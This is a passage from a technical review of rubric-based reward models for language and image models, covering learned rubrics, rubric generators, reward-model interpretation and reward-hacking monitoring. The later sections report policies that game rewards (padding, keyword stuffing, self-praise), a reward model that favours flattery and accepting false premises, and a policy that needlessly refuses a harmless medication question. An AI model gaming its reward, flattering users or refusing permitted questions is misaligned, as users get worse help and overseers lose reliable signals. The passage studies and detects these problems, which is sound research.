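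The new labels therefore added at most 2.76 points to Qwen3-8B's average, and probably less, because explicit instructions of any kind would provide some of that gain. The Arena-Hard prompt, which requires no labelled pairs, provides 4.56 of the 6.54 points gained on RewardBench 2, but only 0.41 of the 2.76 points gained on average. With Qwen3-32B, it beats the learned rubric on RewardBench 2, by 83.22 to 82.27. Whether the labels come from humans seems to matter little. A rubric learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback gave Qwen3-8B an average of 84.42, only 0.18 points below the rubric learned from human labels. But GPT-4's judgments also depend on human supervision, so this result shows only that the supervision can be indirect.

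None of the ablations removes or shuffles the labels, so we don't know how much of the 2.76 points came from the 70 human decisions. If Qwen3-32B wrote an equally good rubric from pairs with random labels, or from prompts alone, the comparisons would have contributed nothing.

Benchmark labels also influenced the method's design. Xie and colleagues compared rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and chose Qwen3-32B because its rubrics worked best across judges. They then reported results on the same benchmarks. Someone applying the method in a new field would need more labels to make such choices.

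For a developer who already has a capable judge, the earlier human work is already done, so 70 is a fair count of the new labels. A more sensible baseline is the HelpSteer3 subset from which the pairs came, and the 70 pairs are 1.5% of it. This reduction in labelling depends on the judge's existing preferences being close to those the developer wants. Xie and colleagues warn that a rubric learned from general conversation may miss what matters in specialised fields.

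Careful human labels can still be valuable when the aim is to improve on existing judges. In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, data filtered by language models alone improved a reward model by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for data filtered by people. In another, human labels raised the score by 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and the answers, by 1.1 when they also had written guidelines for each pair, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. One well-checked label may be as useful as several quick ones, and a count of pairs doesn't show this either.

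### Learning weights for image criteria

Auto-Rubric selects criteria for their variety and leaves the judge to weigh them. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead selects and weights criteria by how well they predict human choices. It is designed for text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt. The judge is a vision-language model, which can read both text and images. For each criterion, the score s is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an image satisfies it. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

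The method begins with 256 human preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash examines each pair, explains why people might prefer the winning image, and turns its explanation into general criteria. The judge then scores both images on every criterion. If d_ij is the first image's score minus the second's for pair i and criterion j, and z_i is 1 when people preferred the first image and −1 when they preferred the second, the method finds weights w_j that minimise

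λ Σ_j |w_j| − Σ_i log sigmoid(z_i Σ_j w_j d_ij)

The second term is the Bradley–Terry penalty used for ordinary reward models, with a weighted checklist in place of the neural network's score. The first term penalizes the total absolute weight, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A criterion that predicts little, or repeats another, gets a weight of exactly zero because any weight on it would increase the first term more than it reduced the second. Statisticians call this sparse logistic regression. The method then keeps up to 20 criteria with the largest positive weights. It discards those with negative weights because meeting one would lower an image's reward.

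The algorithm next mines hard pairs by sampling 16 that the current rubric ranks wrongly. These include near misses, confident errors, and pairs in which both images score highly but in the wrong order. The algorithm drops any pair it has already selected more than four times, since the label may be wrong or the difference unlearnable. Gemini diagnoses what the rubric overlooked and writes new criteria, and the regression runs again on the enlarged set. After ten rounds, the method returns the rubric that was most accurate on separate validation pairs.

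This design makes better use of each label than Auto-Rubric, which uses a label only to accept or reject criteria for its own pair. In the regression, a criterion inspired by one pair must help explain the other 255. On the 1,000 expert-labelled text-to-image pairs in the MMRB2 benchmark, adding hard-pair mining and a more varied starting sample raised accuracy from 60.3% to 62.5%. When Kao and colleagues adapted Auto-Rubric to images, it reached only 57.5% with the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. But they were testing a rival method, and it wasn't built for images, so this is only modest evidence that regression works better than selecting for diversity.

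The improvement over an unaided judge depends on the baseline. Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B is right in 26.5% of cases when it scores each image separately, counting every tie as an error, or 58.0% with half credit for ties. Given both images together, it reaches 59.4%, so the learned rubric's advantage is about three points. Two trained reward models, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, score 59.4% and 59.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the best learned rubric scores 71.4%, compared with 70.8% when Gemini compares the images without a rubric. Again, most of the accuracy comes from the judge. For a strong judge, the rubric's main benefit may be that it produces usable scores for single images, which reinforcement learning needs.

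On the test data that matches its own training set, HPSv3 scores 74.0%, while the rubrics score 63.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 70.0% with Gemini. HPSv3 evidently learned something about those labellers from its large dataset that 256 pairs and a general-purpose judge did not provide.

The method also relies on labels beyond the 256 pairs. Kao and colleagues chose informative pairs by using an existing reward model to estimate how strongly one image would be preferred, and they used additional pairs for validation. They say the method needs less than 0.01% of the annotated preference data. However, their cost table lists 10,000 to 798,000 pairs for conventional image reward models, so 256 pairs is between 0.03% and 2.6% of that data.

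### What readable weights add and what they cost

Because the weights are visible, a developer can check what the reward favours before training a policy on it. In one of the rubrics published by Kao and colleagues, the top criterion is realistic and sophisticated lighting, with a weight of 1.52, while including all the main subjects in the prompt has a weight of 0.10. Suppose one image has a 0.9 probability of meeting the lighting criterion and a 0.1 probability of including the subjects, while another has 0.5 and 0.9. The first image scores 0.61 higher on lighting and 0.08 lower on subjects, so its combined score on these two criteria is higher.

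The same rubric contains two conflicting rules. One, with a weight of 0.76, favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy when an image looks much better. The other, with a weight of 0.02, is that an image should not leave out requested objects to look more appealing. Kao and colleagues criticise conventional reward models for overvaluing attractive images, but their own rubric may have learned part of the same preference, since it gives the first rule far more weight. A developer can delete the first rule or raise the weight of the second.

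However, a small weight doesn't always mean a quality is unimportant. Another criterion in this rubric also requires all requested objects and has a weight of 0.50. When criteria overlap, the regression can assign most of the weight to one and little to the other. A large weight can also result from chance in the sample. In another published rubric, the criterion with the second-largest weight, 1.70, describes how glass sculptures should look. Few prompts mention glass sculptures, so in a set of 256 pairs that weight may depend on a handful of examples.

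Kao and colleagues used the rubric as a reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. The model's accuracy on short prompts in TIIF, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 65.3% to 71.6%, compared with 68.8% when trained with HPSv3. Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This result may not hold for other kinds of image because the test used only 20 prompts.

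Learning the rubric takes two to four hours on four GPUs, but scoring each image with it then takes 20 calls to the judge. Kao and colleagues estimate that this requires about 21 times as much computation per image as a reward model built on a vision-language model, and about 3,400 times as much as older, smaller reward models. Their training setup generates 24 images for each of 48 prompts at a time. Scoring one batch takes 23,040 calls, and 500 batches would take 11.5 million. Whether this is cheaper than collecting more labels depends on the price of judge calls and labels, and on how long the developer keeps using the rubric.

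Because the weights are readable, users can find criteria that have little effect on the reward and drop them to save calls. In the rubric with the lighting criterion, the six lowest-weighted of the 19 criteria hold 4% of the total weight. Dropping them would save almost a third of the calls and could change an image's reward by at most 0.43 on a scale that runs to 10.75.

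## Generating a separate rubric for each prompt

A rubric that applies to every prompt can include a criterion about following the user's instructions, but it can't list those instructions. For example, in one prompt from the benchmark RewardBench, the user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer is a single paragraph, and the other exceeds the limit. Two trained judges working without a rubric chose the longer answer, and one wrote that both answers were within the limit. With a reusable criterion about following instructions, like the one in Auto-Rubric, a judge could still miss the limit or fail to check it. A prompt-specific rubric lists the limit as a separate criterion.

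Hiring experts to write a rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts is too expensive, and generating rubrics from reference answers requires someone to have solved the tasks first. A rubric generator is a language model trained to write the criteria instead. It learns from preference pairs, which many developers already have.

In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, prompt-specific criteria did better than generic ones when both were combined with the same weighted sum. But the model that wrote the prompt-specific criteria could see the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from those answers.

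### OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on rubrics that explain existing preferences. GPT-4.1-mini writes these rubrics from a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It first extracts the prompt's explicit requirements as "hard rules". It then lists concrete differences between the answers and turns each into a "principle", a general quality that good answers share. For the character prompt, the trained generator wrote three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as using original expressions and avoiding unnecessary elaboration.

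The instructions forbid principles that mention particular facts or names. If the preferred answer correctly calls Zeus a myth, a principle can require accuracy but can't mention Zeus. This stops the rubric from simply describing the winning answer, but it also removes facts that would help a weak judge. For the question about stones in the ureter, a principle couldn't name non-contrast CT as the right scan, so the judge would have to know that already.

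The team then applies label-consistency filtering. A model compares the two answers using the new rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the model's choice doesn't match the label. They fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B on the remaining data. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learns to compare two answers using that rubric. Since the generated rubric doesn't depend on the answers, a developer can store it and reuse it for every answer to the same prompt.

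In the February 2026 version, the trained pair averages 70.1% across ten benchmark scores, compared with 61.7% for the best rival with 7 billion parameters. Untrained Qwen3-8B reaches 57.7% when it writes its own rubrics and judges with them. The trained pair beats the 7-billion-parameter rival by 9.5 to 19.8 points on the five tests of instruction following, where prompts contain explicit constraints, and by 1.5 to 6.0 points on the other five. This fits the idea that a separate rubric mainly helps with requirements that a general one can't include.

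The method requires no new human labels, but it depends on many earlier judgments by people and models. For science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues generated answers with open models and used two existing reward models to pick the best and worst. One was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on millions of preference pairs. A rubric that explains these labels therefore reflects human preferences only indirectly, through the preferences of a reward model.

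OpenRubrics trains its generator and judge separately. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from similar models but trains them together. Its method, Rubric-ARM, holds the generator fixed while reinforcement learning improves the judge, then holds the judge fixed and rewards the generator whenever its rubric leads the judge to the labelled preference. Repeating this cycle raises the average from 70.1% to 74.8%. Updating the generator first in each cycle gives only 72.4%, probably because the generator then learns from the errors of an unprepared judge.

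The judge in Rubric-ARM also receives a reward for addressing every criterion before giving its verdict, and without this reward the average falls to 72.6%. The generator receives a reward only for agreement with the label, so its training does not favour the labeller's actual reasons over other criteria that happen to produce the same choice.

### Writing criteria after reading both answers

Both methods train the judge along with the generator, so their scores don't show how much the rubrics contribute. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tested its generator with a frozen judge, an ordinary Qwen3-8B that receives the rubric in its prompt.

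Their method adds a step before writing any criteria, in which a large model, Qwen3-235B, profiles each answer separately. The model selects the relevant dimensions of quality, such as logical consistency or safety, and supports each assessment with a passage from the prompt and one from the answer. It then compares the two profiles and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. After filtering for label consistency, the team trains an 8-billion-parameter generator on about 3,000 examples.

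The frozen judge averages 85.8% on three benchmarks with these rubrics, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the profiling step, and 76.4% with no rubric. Profiling therefore seems to matter more than having a rubric at all. The difference is largest on RM-Bench, where rubrics add 11.4 points with profiling and 0.3 without it.

A low baseline may exaggerate the gain, though. In the CDRRM experiments, Qwen3-8B without a rubric scored 79.7% on RewardBench and 74.7% on RM-Bench, but *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports 89.1% and 80.1% for the same model, also without a rubric. Against the higher baseline, CDRRM's rubrics would add 1.3 points on RewardBench and 6.0 on RM-Bench. Different prompts or settings could explain this discrepancy, but it also makes it risky to compare prompt-specific and reusable rubrics using scores from separate papers.

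Training the generator on more data barely helps. Liu and colleagues report an average of 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000. Fine-tuning the judge on another 3,000 examples raises the average from 85.8% to 87.0%, and the average then levels off. As with Auto-Rubric's 70 pairs, these example counts leave out the supervision that went into a stronger model, here the 235-billion-parameter teacher.

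The same study looked for redundant criteria in the OpenRubrics data, where most rubrics have at least seven. The team randomly deleted up to three criteria per rubric from the training data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on validation data was 95.65% before the deletions and never fell by more than 0.42 points. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. But the result would look the same if the model made little use of the rubric and judged the answers mostly without it. Replacing the criteria with irrelevant or contradictory ones and checking whether accuracy drops could distinguish between these explanations.

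Unlike the OpenRubrics generator, CDRRM's generator reads both answers before writing a rubric. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a concise paragraph, while the other is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. The generated rubric requires a summary that isn't cut off and forbids headings and bullet points the user didn't request. A generator that saw only the prompt would be unlikely to produce the first rule, which identifies a real fault in the longer answer.

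The second rule is less convincing, because the rubric makes it a hard rule even though the user never ruled out headings. A generator that has seen both answers can pick one and then write rules that the other breaks. It also can't write a single rubric for all answers to a prompt. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs, and each could get different rules.

### When a model's own rubrics mislead it

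OpenRubrics and CDRRM both learn from rubrics written by a stronger model. In April 2026, Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether a model could learn from its own rubrics instead, with preference labels as the only supervision. They first trained each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback to judge without rubrics.

When these judges received a rubric written by their own base model, it usually made almost no difference to their confidence in the right answer. To find out why, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. They then selected 300 difficult RM-Bench pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric:

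| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

So the judges do respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric makes them perform worse than no rubric. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly by whether they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a "good" rubric here is partly one that points to the right answer.

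C2 uses this effect to create training data without asking anyone to write or rate a rubric. For each labelled pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair with each of them. The margin measures how strongly it favours the labelled answer when it uses rubric r:

m(r) = log p(preferred answer | r) − log p(other answer | r)

Let m₀ be the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if m(r) is greater than both m₀ and 0, and misleading if m(r) is less than both. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 60% probability without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still makes the right choice. If the model starts at 40%, a rubric that raises this to 45% isn't helpful, because the choice is still wrong.

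For each pair of answers, the researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. They train the generator to prefer the first to the second, and they train the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it compares the answers. They reward the judge separately for labeling the rubric correctly and for choosing the right answer. After training, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and judges the pair again without one.

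The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks:

| Method | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Judge trained without rubrics | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Same judge with its base model's rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Same judge with rubrics from a 32B model | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

With Qwen3-8B, C2 does as well as using rubrics from a model four times as large. With Tulu3, it scores 3.3 points higher than the judge trained without rubrics but 12.1 points lower than the judge given external rubrics. A weak model apparently can't make up for its limited judgment by sorting its own rubrics. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the judge without rubrics, but it still scores roughly two points higher on RewardBench when that judge uses the extra tokens for voting.

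The ability to reject rubrics contributes more than the trained generator. Replacing the C2 judge with the one trained without rubrics lowers Qwen3-8B's average over three benchmarks by 2.3 points, while replacing the trained generator with the base model lowers it by 1.5. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90% in another test, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3 and mostly good rubrics, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, perhaps because it rejected some useful rubrics.

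When the judge rejects a rubric, its final choice is harder to interpret because no rubric explains it. A developer would need to record each rejection, or they might mistake the ignored rubric for the reason for the decision.

### What label-consistency filtering lets through

OpenRubrics and CDRRM keep a rubric if it leads a model to the labelled preference. C2's training data shows that passing this check proves little about a rubric's quality. With 16 attempts per pair, Tulu3 produced at least one helpful and one misleading rubric for 4,903 of 5,000 pairs, and Qwen3-8B did so for 4,648. Swapping the labels would make every misleading rubric count as helpful. The models could therefore write a rubric that justified the wrong label for 93% to 98% of pairs.

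A filter that allows one attempt per pair will catch more wrong labels, but it may still let most of them through. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and that rubrics pass the filter for 95% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones. After filtering, 8.6% of the remaining labels are wrong, and each wrong label comes with a plausible explanation. A generator trained on this data learns the mistaken reasons along with the sound ones.

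The filter can also accept rubrics that do nothing. If a judge would choose the labelled answer 80% of the time without a rubric, a rubric the judge ignores will pass 80% of the time. C2's rule is stricter because it counts a rubric as helpful only if the judgment is better with it than without it. But C2 also relies on the labels, so a wrong label would train its judge to accept misleading rubrics and reject helpful ones.

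The filter may also remove good data. If people prefer short answers and the judge prefers long ones, the judge may reject correct labels even after reading a sensible rubric. The remaining data would match the judge's preferences more closely than the original labels did. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that its rubrics may keep biases from the models and datasets used to produce them. Having people check a sample of both accepted and rejected pairs would show which kind of error is more common.

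### Paying for critiques instead of more labels

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses human critiques, which are written explanations of why one answer is better. A label alone can't show whether a judge's reasons are right. The training data has 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with only a label.

A language model first turns each critique into key points that a sound comparison of the two answers should cover. A second model learns to produce such key points for new pairs, including those without a critique. During training, the judge writes its own critique and chooses an answer, and a verifier marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

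q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 6 / 9, or 0.67. The judge gets no reward for a wrong choice, and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one. Training therefore favours critiques with better reasons among those that reach the right answer. If every attempt on a pair is wrong, the judge revises one of them. It is shown the key points and marks, but not which answer people preferred.

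Li and colleagues compared this with a judge trained on the same 60,000 labels without the critiques. The critiques raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% with Qwen3-4B and from 67.4% to 70.3% with Gemma3-12B. They also improved the judge's reasons. GPT-5.5 compared each critique with a human one and found that, with the full method, 17.1% of Gemma3-12B's correct choices had an unreliable critique. Removing the score for key points from the reward raised that share to 25.8%.

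These results show that adding critiques to a fixed set of labels helps. But a critique takes longer to write than a label, so the results don't show that time is better spent on critiques than on more labels. The team also varied the number of critiques from zero to 12,000 and found steady gains, but used all 60,000 labels each time.

One of their baselines gives a rough idea of how many labeled pairs a pair with a critique can replace. RC-GRPO, an earlier method that rewards agreement with human critiques, can use only the 12,000 pairs that have them. With Qwen3-4B it reached 65.9%, the same as training on all 60,000 labels, and with Gemma3-12B it was 0.8 points behind. If the critiques account for this, a pair with a critique was as useful as up to five pairs with only a label. But extra labels may have stopped helping long before 60,000, in which case 12,000 labels without critiques might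 have done nearly as well. Training on those 12,000 labels alone would test this.

After training, EnGRICH discards the verifier and the model that writes key points. The finished judge returns a critique and a choice, without a checklist. Developers get better reasons for individual decisions, but they have no criteria to edit or separate verdicts to count.

### Recovering an overview from many rubrics

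Prompt-specific rubrics make individual judgments easier to understand, but they make it harder to see what gets rewarded overall. The version of the OpenRubrics data used for CDRRM has 35,600 examples. With seven criteria each, that is about 250,000 criteria, which would take almost 350 hours to read at five seconds each, and the generator will write more for new prompts. With a reusable rubric, staff can read the whole list before training and change a rule they dislike. To make the same change to prompt-specific rubrics, they would have to retrain the generator or edit its output for every prompt.

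Grouping the criteria can recover part of the overview. Some systems already provide labels for this. C2 gives each checklist question a name, such as "helpfulness" or "safety", and CDRRM assigns its assessments to dimensions of quality. Without such labels, a developer can turn the criteria into embeddings, cluster those with similar meanings, and have a person name each cluster after reading a sample of its criteria.

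Two of the published example rubrics include a criterion for balanced analysis. For a question about investing in carbon capture, the analysis should acknowledge benefits and challenges, and for a question about whether a thumb war is violent, it should acknowledge several perspectives. Each criterion looks reasonable by itself, but if the same principle appeared in half of all rubrics, the developer would learn that the reward favours balance even when users ask for an opinion, as the user did in the carbon capture example.

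Clusters need careful reading because similarly worded criteria can require opposite things. "Be fewer than two paragraphs" and "explain the topic at length" might both end up under "length". Frequency can also be misleading, because a criterion that appears in every rubric has little influence if both answers nearly always satisfy it. If the judge records a verdict for each criterion, the developer can count how often the two answers get different verdicts in each group and how often the answer with the better verdict wins. These counts resemble the coverage and precision that Xie and colleagues calculated for their five headings.

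A developer could also compromise by generating only the hard rules for each prompt and merging the principles into one reusable rubric of about a page. Hard rules come from the prompt, so anyone who reads the prompt can check them. Principles are general by design, and many of them repeat. Merging them would let people read the general preferences in one place, and the judge would still see hard rules such as the paragraph limit. It might reduce accuracy if principles tailored to the prompt matter, which the ablations of OpenRubrics, CDRRM and C2 described here don't measure.

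## What rubrics show about the behaviour of reward models and trained models

Many developers still train with conventional reward models, which don't state the criteria behind their scores. If a rubric leads a judge to the same choices as one of these models, the rubric's criteria are a reasonable guess at what the model rewards. Rubrics can also help developers monitor a policy during training, because verdicts on individual criteria can show which behaviour is changing while the total reward rises.

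### Fitting a rubric to a reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced ARGO, a method from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to search for rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. It starts with prompts that each have two responses. The reward model gives a probability that the first response is better, and a judge following a candidate rubric gives its own probability for the same pair. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed, so only the rubric changes. The search tries to minimise the average gap between the two probabilities:

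min over rubrics of E[ KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the reward model's probability and q the judge's, it equals p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of being better, the penalty is 0 when the judge's probability is also 80%, 0.09 when it is 60%, and 0.83 when it is 20%. A rubric is therefore penalized most when the judge reverses a confident choice by the reward model. If the reward model's probability is 52% and the judge's is 48%, they pick different responses, but the penalty is only 0.003.

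In each round of the search, a language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria and a scoring scheme. The judge applies every rubric to a set of training pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model. A reinforcement learning update then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Finally, ARGO reviews the attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

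### What the fitted rubrics revealed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from expert raters who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

A top-scoring rubric for the general users lists relevance first, then concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, which it describes as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy comes fourth of eight categories. According to the rubric, the reward model also appears to favour accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and to penalise refusing to guess when the user invites speculation. If someone asked why a city's population had halved when it hadn't, such a reward model might score a confident explanation above a correction. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on these preferences could make a policy more flattering, as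 happened with GPT-4o, and more prone to errors that users notice only on closer reading.

The expert raters' rubric puts more weight on restraint and factual accuracy. It favours giving the exact answer requested with few extras, and penalises lists of options, invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. When key information is missing, a response scores higher for asking one targeted question than for guessing. The rubric also favours keeping refusals under 60 words.

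These differences come from the data as well as the raters. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so a criterion might appear in one rubric because the fault it describes was common in that group's data. Separating the two explanations would require examining the preference data itself, as a method called WIMHF does.

Sodhi and colleagues also studied a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked. The fitted rubric ranked content, layout and typography above usability and reliability, and in one example the reward model favoured a page with broken buttons because its layout was better. The model may have learned exactly what the raters were judging, but it would be a mistake to use it as the only reward for a policy that is supposed to build working pages. The researchers suggest adding a separate signal for functionality.

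### What a fitted rubric leaves out

On held-out pairs from the general users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, and those fitted to the original human labels were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the human choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. But they don't say which labels they used to score the rubrics fitted to human labels. If they used the reward model's labels, the test favours the rubrics fitted to those labels. If they used human labels, disagreement between people, like that among the InstructGPT contractors, limits the score these rubrics can reach.

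Random guessing would match the reward model on half the pairs, so 76% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some of the remaining 24% may be pairs where the reward model's preference was weak. In others, the judge may have misapplied the right criterion, or the reward model may reward something the rubric doesn't mention.

The 76% could also overstate how much the rubric explains, because a capable judge would agree with the reward model on many pairs without a rubric. Sodhi and colleagues don't report the agreement rate for a judge without one.

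The omissions matter more in training than the percentage suggests. A policy generates its own responses rather than drawing them from the dataset used to fit the rubric, and it will exploit any feature that scores well, including one that affected only a few of the original pairs. A developer could look for such features by reading the disagreements where the reward model was most confident.

Raising a rubric's agreement with the reward model can also make it less informative about trade-offs. For the expert raters, the rubrics from the first 200 training steps contain many caps, such as limiting the overall score to 3 if a response invents a citation. Those from the next 400 steps give each category a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. In the last 400 steps, most of the caps and weights are gone, and the judge decides how to combine the criteria.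 These rubrics match the reward model best, but like the single rating in *Rubrics as Rewards*, they don't record how much each criterion counted. The published excerpt for general users has no numerical weights either, so the finding that deliverables outrank accuracy depends on the order of the categories and the remark about minor inaccuracies.

Sodhi and colleagues also note that ARGO learns only one rubric per domain, which may be too coarse if people want different things from a sales report and a legal document. They don't know whether editing a rubric would remove an unwanted preference from a policy trained with it. To find out, they propose changing a criterion, training a policy with the edited rubric, and measuring whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing.

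### Following single criteria during training

When the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can split any change in it into contributions from the criteria. Suppose a policy is learning to answer questions like the one about stones in the ureter, and the developer records the share of responses that meet each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | Step 50 | Step 250 | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
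| Names the right scan | 5 | 80% | 70% | −0.05 |
| Explains why it works | 3 | 40% | 70% | +0.09 |
| Is concise | 2 | 50% | 60% | +0.02 |
| Total reward | | 0.62 | 0.68 | +0.06 |

The policy now recommends the wrong scan more often, but the total reward still rises by 0.06 because its explanations are better and its answers are shorter. A chart of the average reward would therefore look like steady progress. The developer could correct this by increasing the first weight, or by withholding all points from responses that name the wrong scan.

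Small samples can produce a similar pattern by chance. With 256 independent responses at each step, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 70% is about four percentage points, so the fall is probably real. With 64 responses, it is about eight points, and the fall could easily be due to chance. The developer should also use the same prompts at both steps, since harder prompts would lower the pass rate even if the policy hadn't changed.

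Records of rubric verdicts don't show faults that no criterion covers, and a rising pass rate may mean only that the policy has learned to produce responses that the judge wrongly passes. Finding these problems requires reading the responses as well as counting the verdicts.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this reading and uses the results to revise the rubric during training. An analysis model examines each of the policy's responses alongside the prompt, the current rubric and, where available, a reference answer. It reports any signs of reward hacking and explains how the rubric may have encouraged the behaviour. It also assesses whether performance is normal for this stage of training and suggests what the policy should learn next.

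A second model summarises the reports for the whole training step. It then reads the last four summaries from a memory of earlier reports and rubric changes, and searches that memory about ten times for similar problems. Using this history, it can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria.

A rubric can reward a useless answer. In one example, a user has missed a dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asks whether to double the next one. The policy refuses to advise and tells the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. Under the old rubric, this refusal could earn 3.25 of the 4 points by avoiding harmful advice, leaving the dose unchanged, recommending a consultation and using cautious language. It would lose only the 0.75 points for practical next steps.

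The memory recorded an earlier attempt to solve this problem by penalising all refusals, after which the policy answered risky questions about doses too directly. AMARIS therefore made a narrower change. It reduced the points for recommending a consultation and for cautious language, added a criterion for standard guidance with warning signs, and subtracted 0.75 points for refusing a harmless question without offering next steps. The same refusal could now earn at most 1.9 of 4.3 points. After the update, the policy told the user not to double the dose and explained when to take or skip the missed one.

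Wu and colleagues also counted the problems that AMARIS reported over three training runs of 400 steps each, in science, medicine and instruction following. In 334 of the 1,200 steps, the main purpose of the rubric update was to correct bad behaviour. The most common problems were padding answers (78 steps), formatting that added no substance (71) and needless refusals (63). Padding was the main problem in 31 of the first 240 steps across the three runs and in only 4 of the last 240. Keyword stuffing, which means inserting relevant terms without using them in the reasoning, became less common and then partly returned.

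The counts come from model-written summaries that the researchers sorted into categories by hand. The researchers report no comparison with human readings of the responses. Reported padding may have declined because the policy stopped padding its answers, or because it padded them in ways the analysis model did not detect.

Most of AMARIS's benefit seems to come from its final rubric rather than from changing the rubric throughout training. Wu and colleagues trained one policy with the initial rubric, one with an evolving rubric, and one with the final version of an evolved rubric from the start. These policies scored 38.9, 41.2 and 40.9 on GPQA-Diamond, and 33.7, 35.5 and 35.5 on HealthBench. The 0.3-point gap between the last two policies on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the variation of about one point between repeated tests of a single model.

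A fixed rubric also makes a training run easier to interpret, because rewards from different steps measure the same thing. In the AMARIS runs, the average number of criteria about correctness fell from about six to four, while the number for optional extras, such as helpful examples, rose from one to more than six. A reward of 0.7 at the end therefore measured something different from the same reward at the start. Developers who use an evolving rubric should save every version and regularly score a sample of responses with a fixed one.

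The analysis uses about 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion over a 400-step run. It lengthened training by only about 5% because it runs in the background.

### Finding when reward hacking begins

To test whether a monitor can recognise reward hacking, researchers need to know when the hacking starts. In ordinary training they don't know this, because they can't observe the true quality of every response and a judge may have several biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward in a test environment called CHERRL.

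One judge scores each response with the rubric, and a second judge checks for a feature that has nothing to do with quality. The policy receives

biased reward = rubric score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α is 0.5. The four features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise of the response's own quality, and a fixed response format. The researchers tested each one on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset and on medical prompts from HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The rubric score comes from a model, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

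Wang and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two measurements, after smoothing, both pass their thresholds. The measurements are the average gap between the biased reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring responses that use the shortcut. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that one response in five receives the 0.5 bonus. To reduce the effect of any single threshold, the team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

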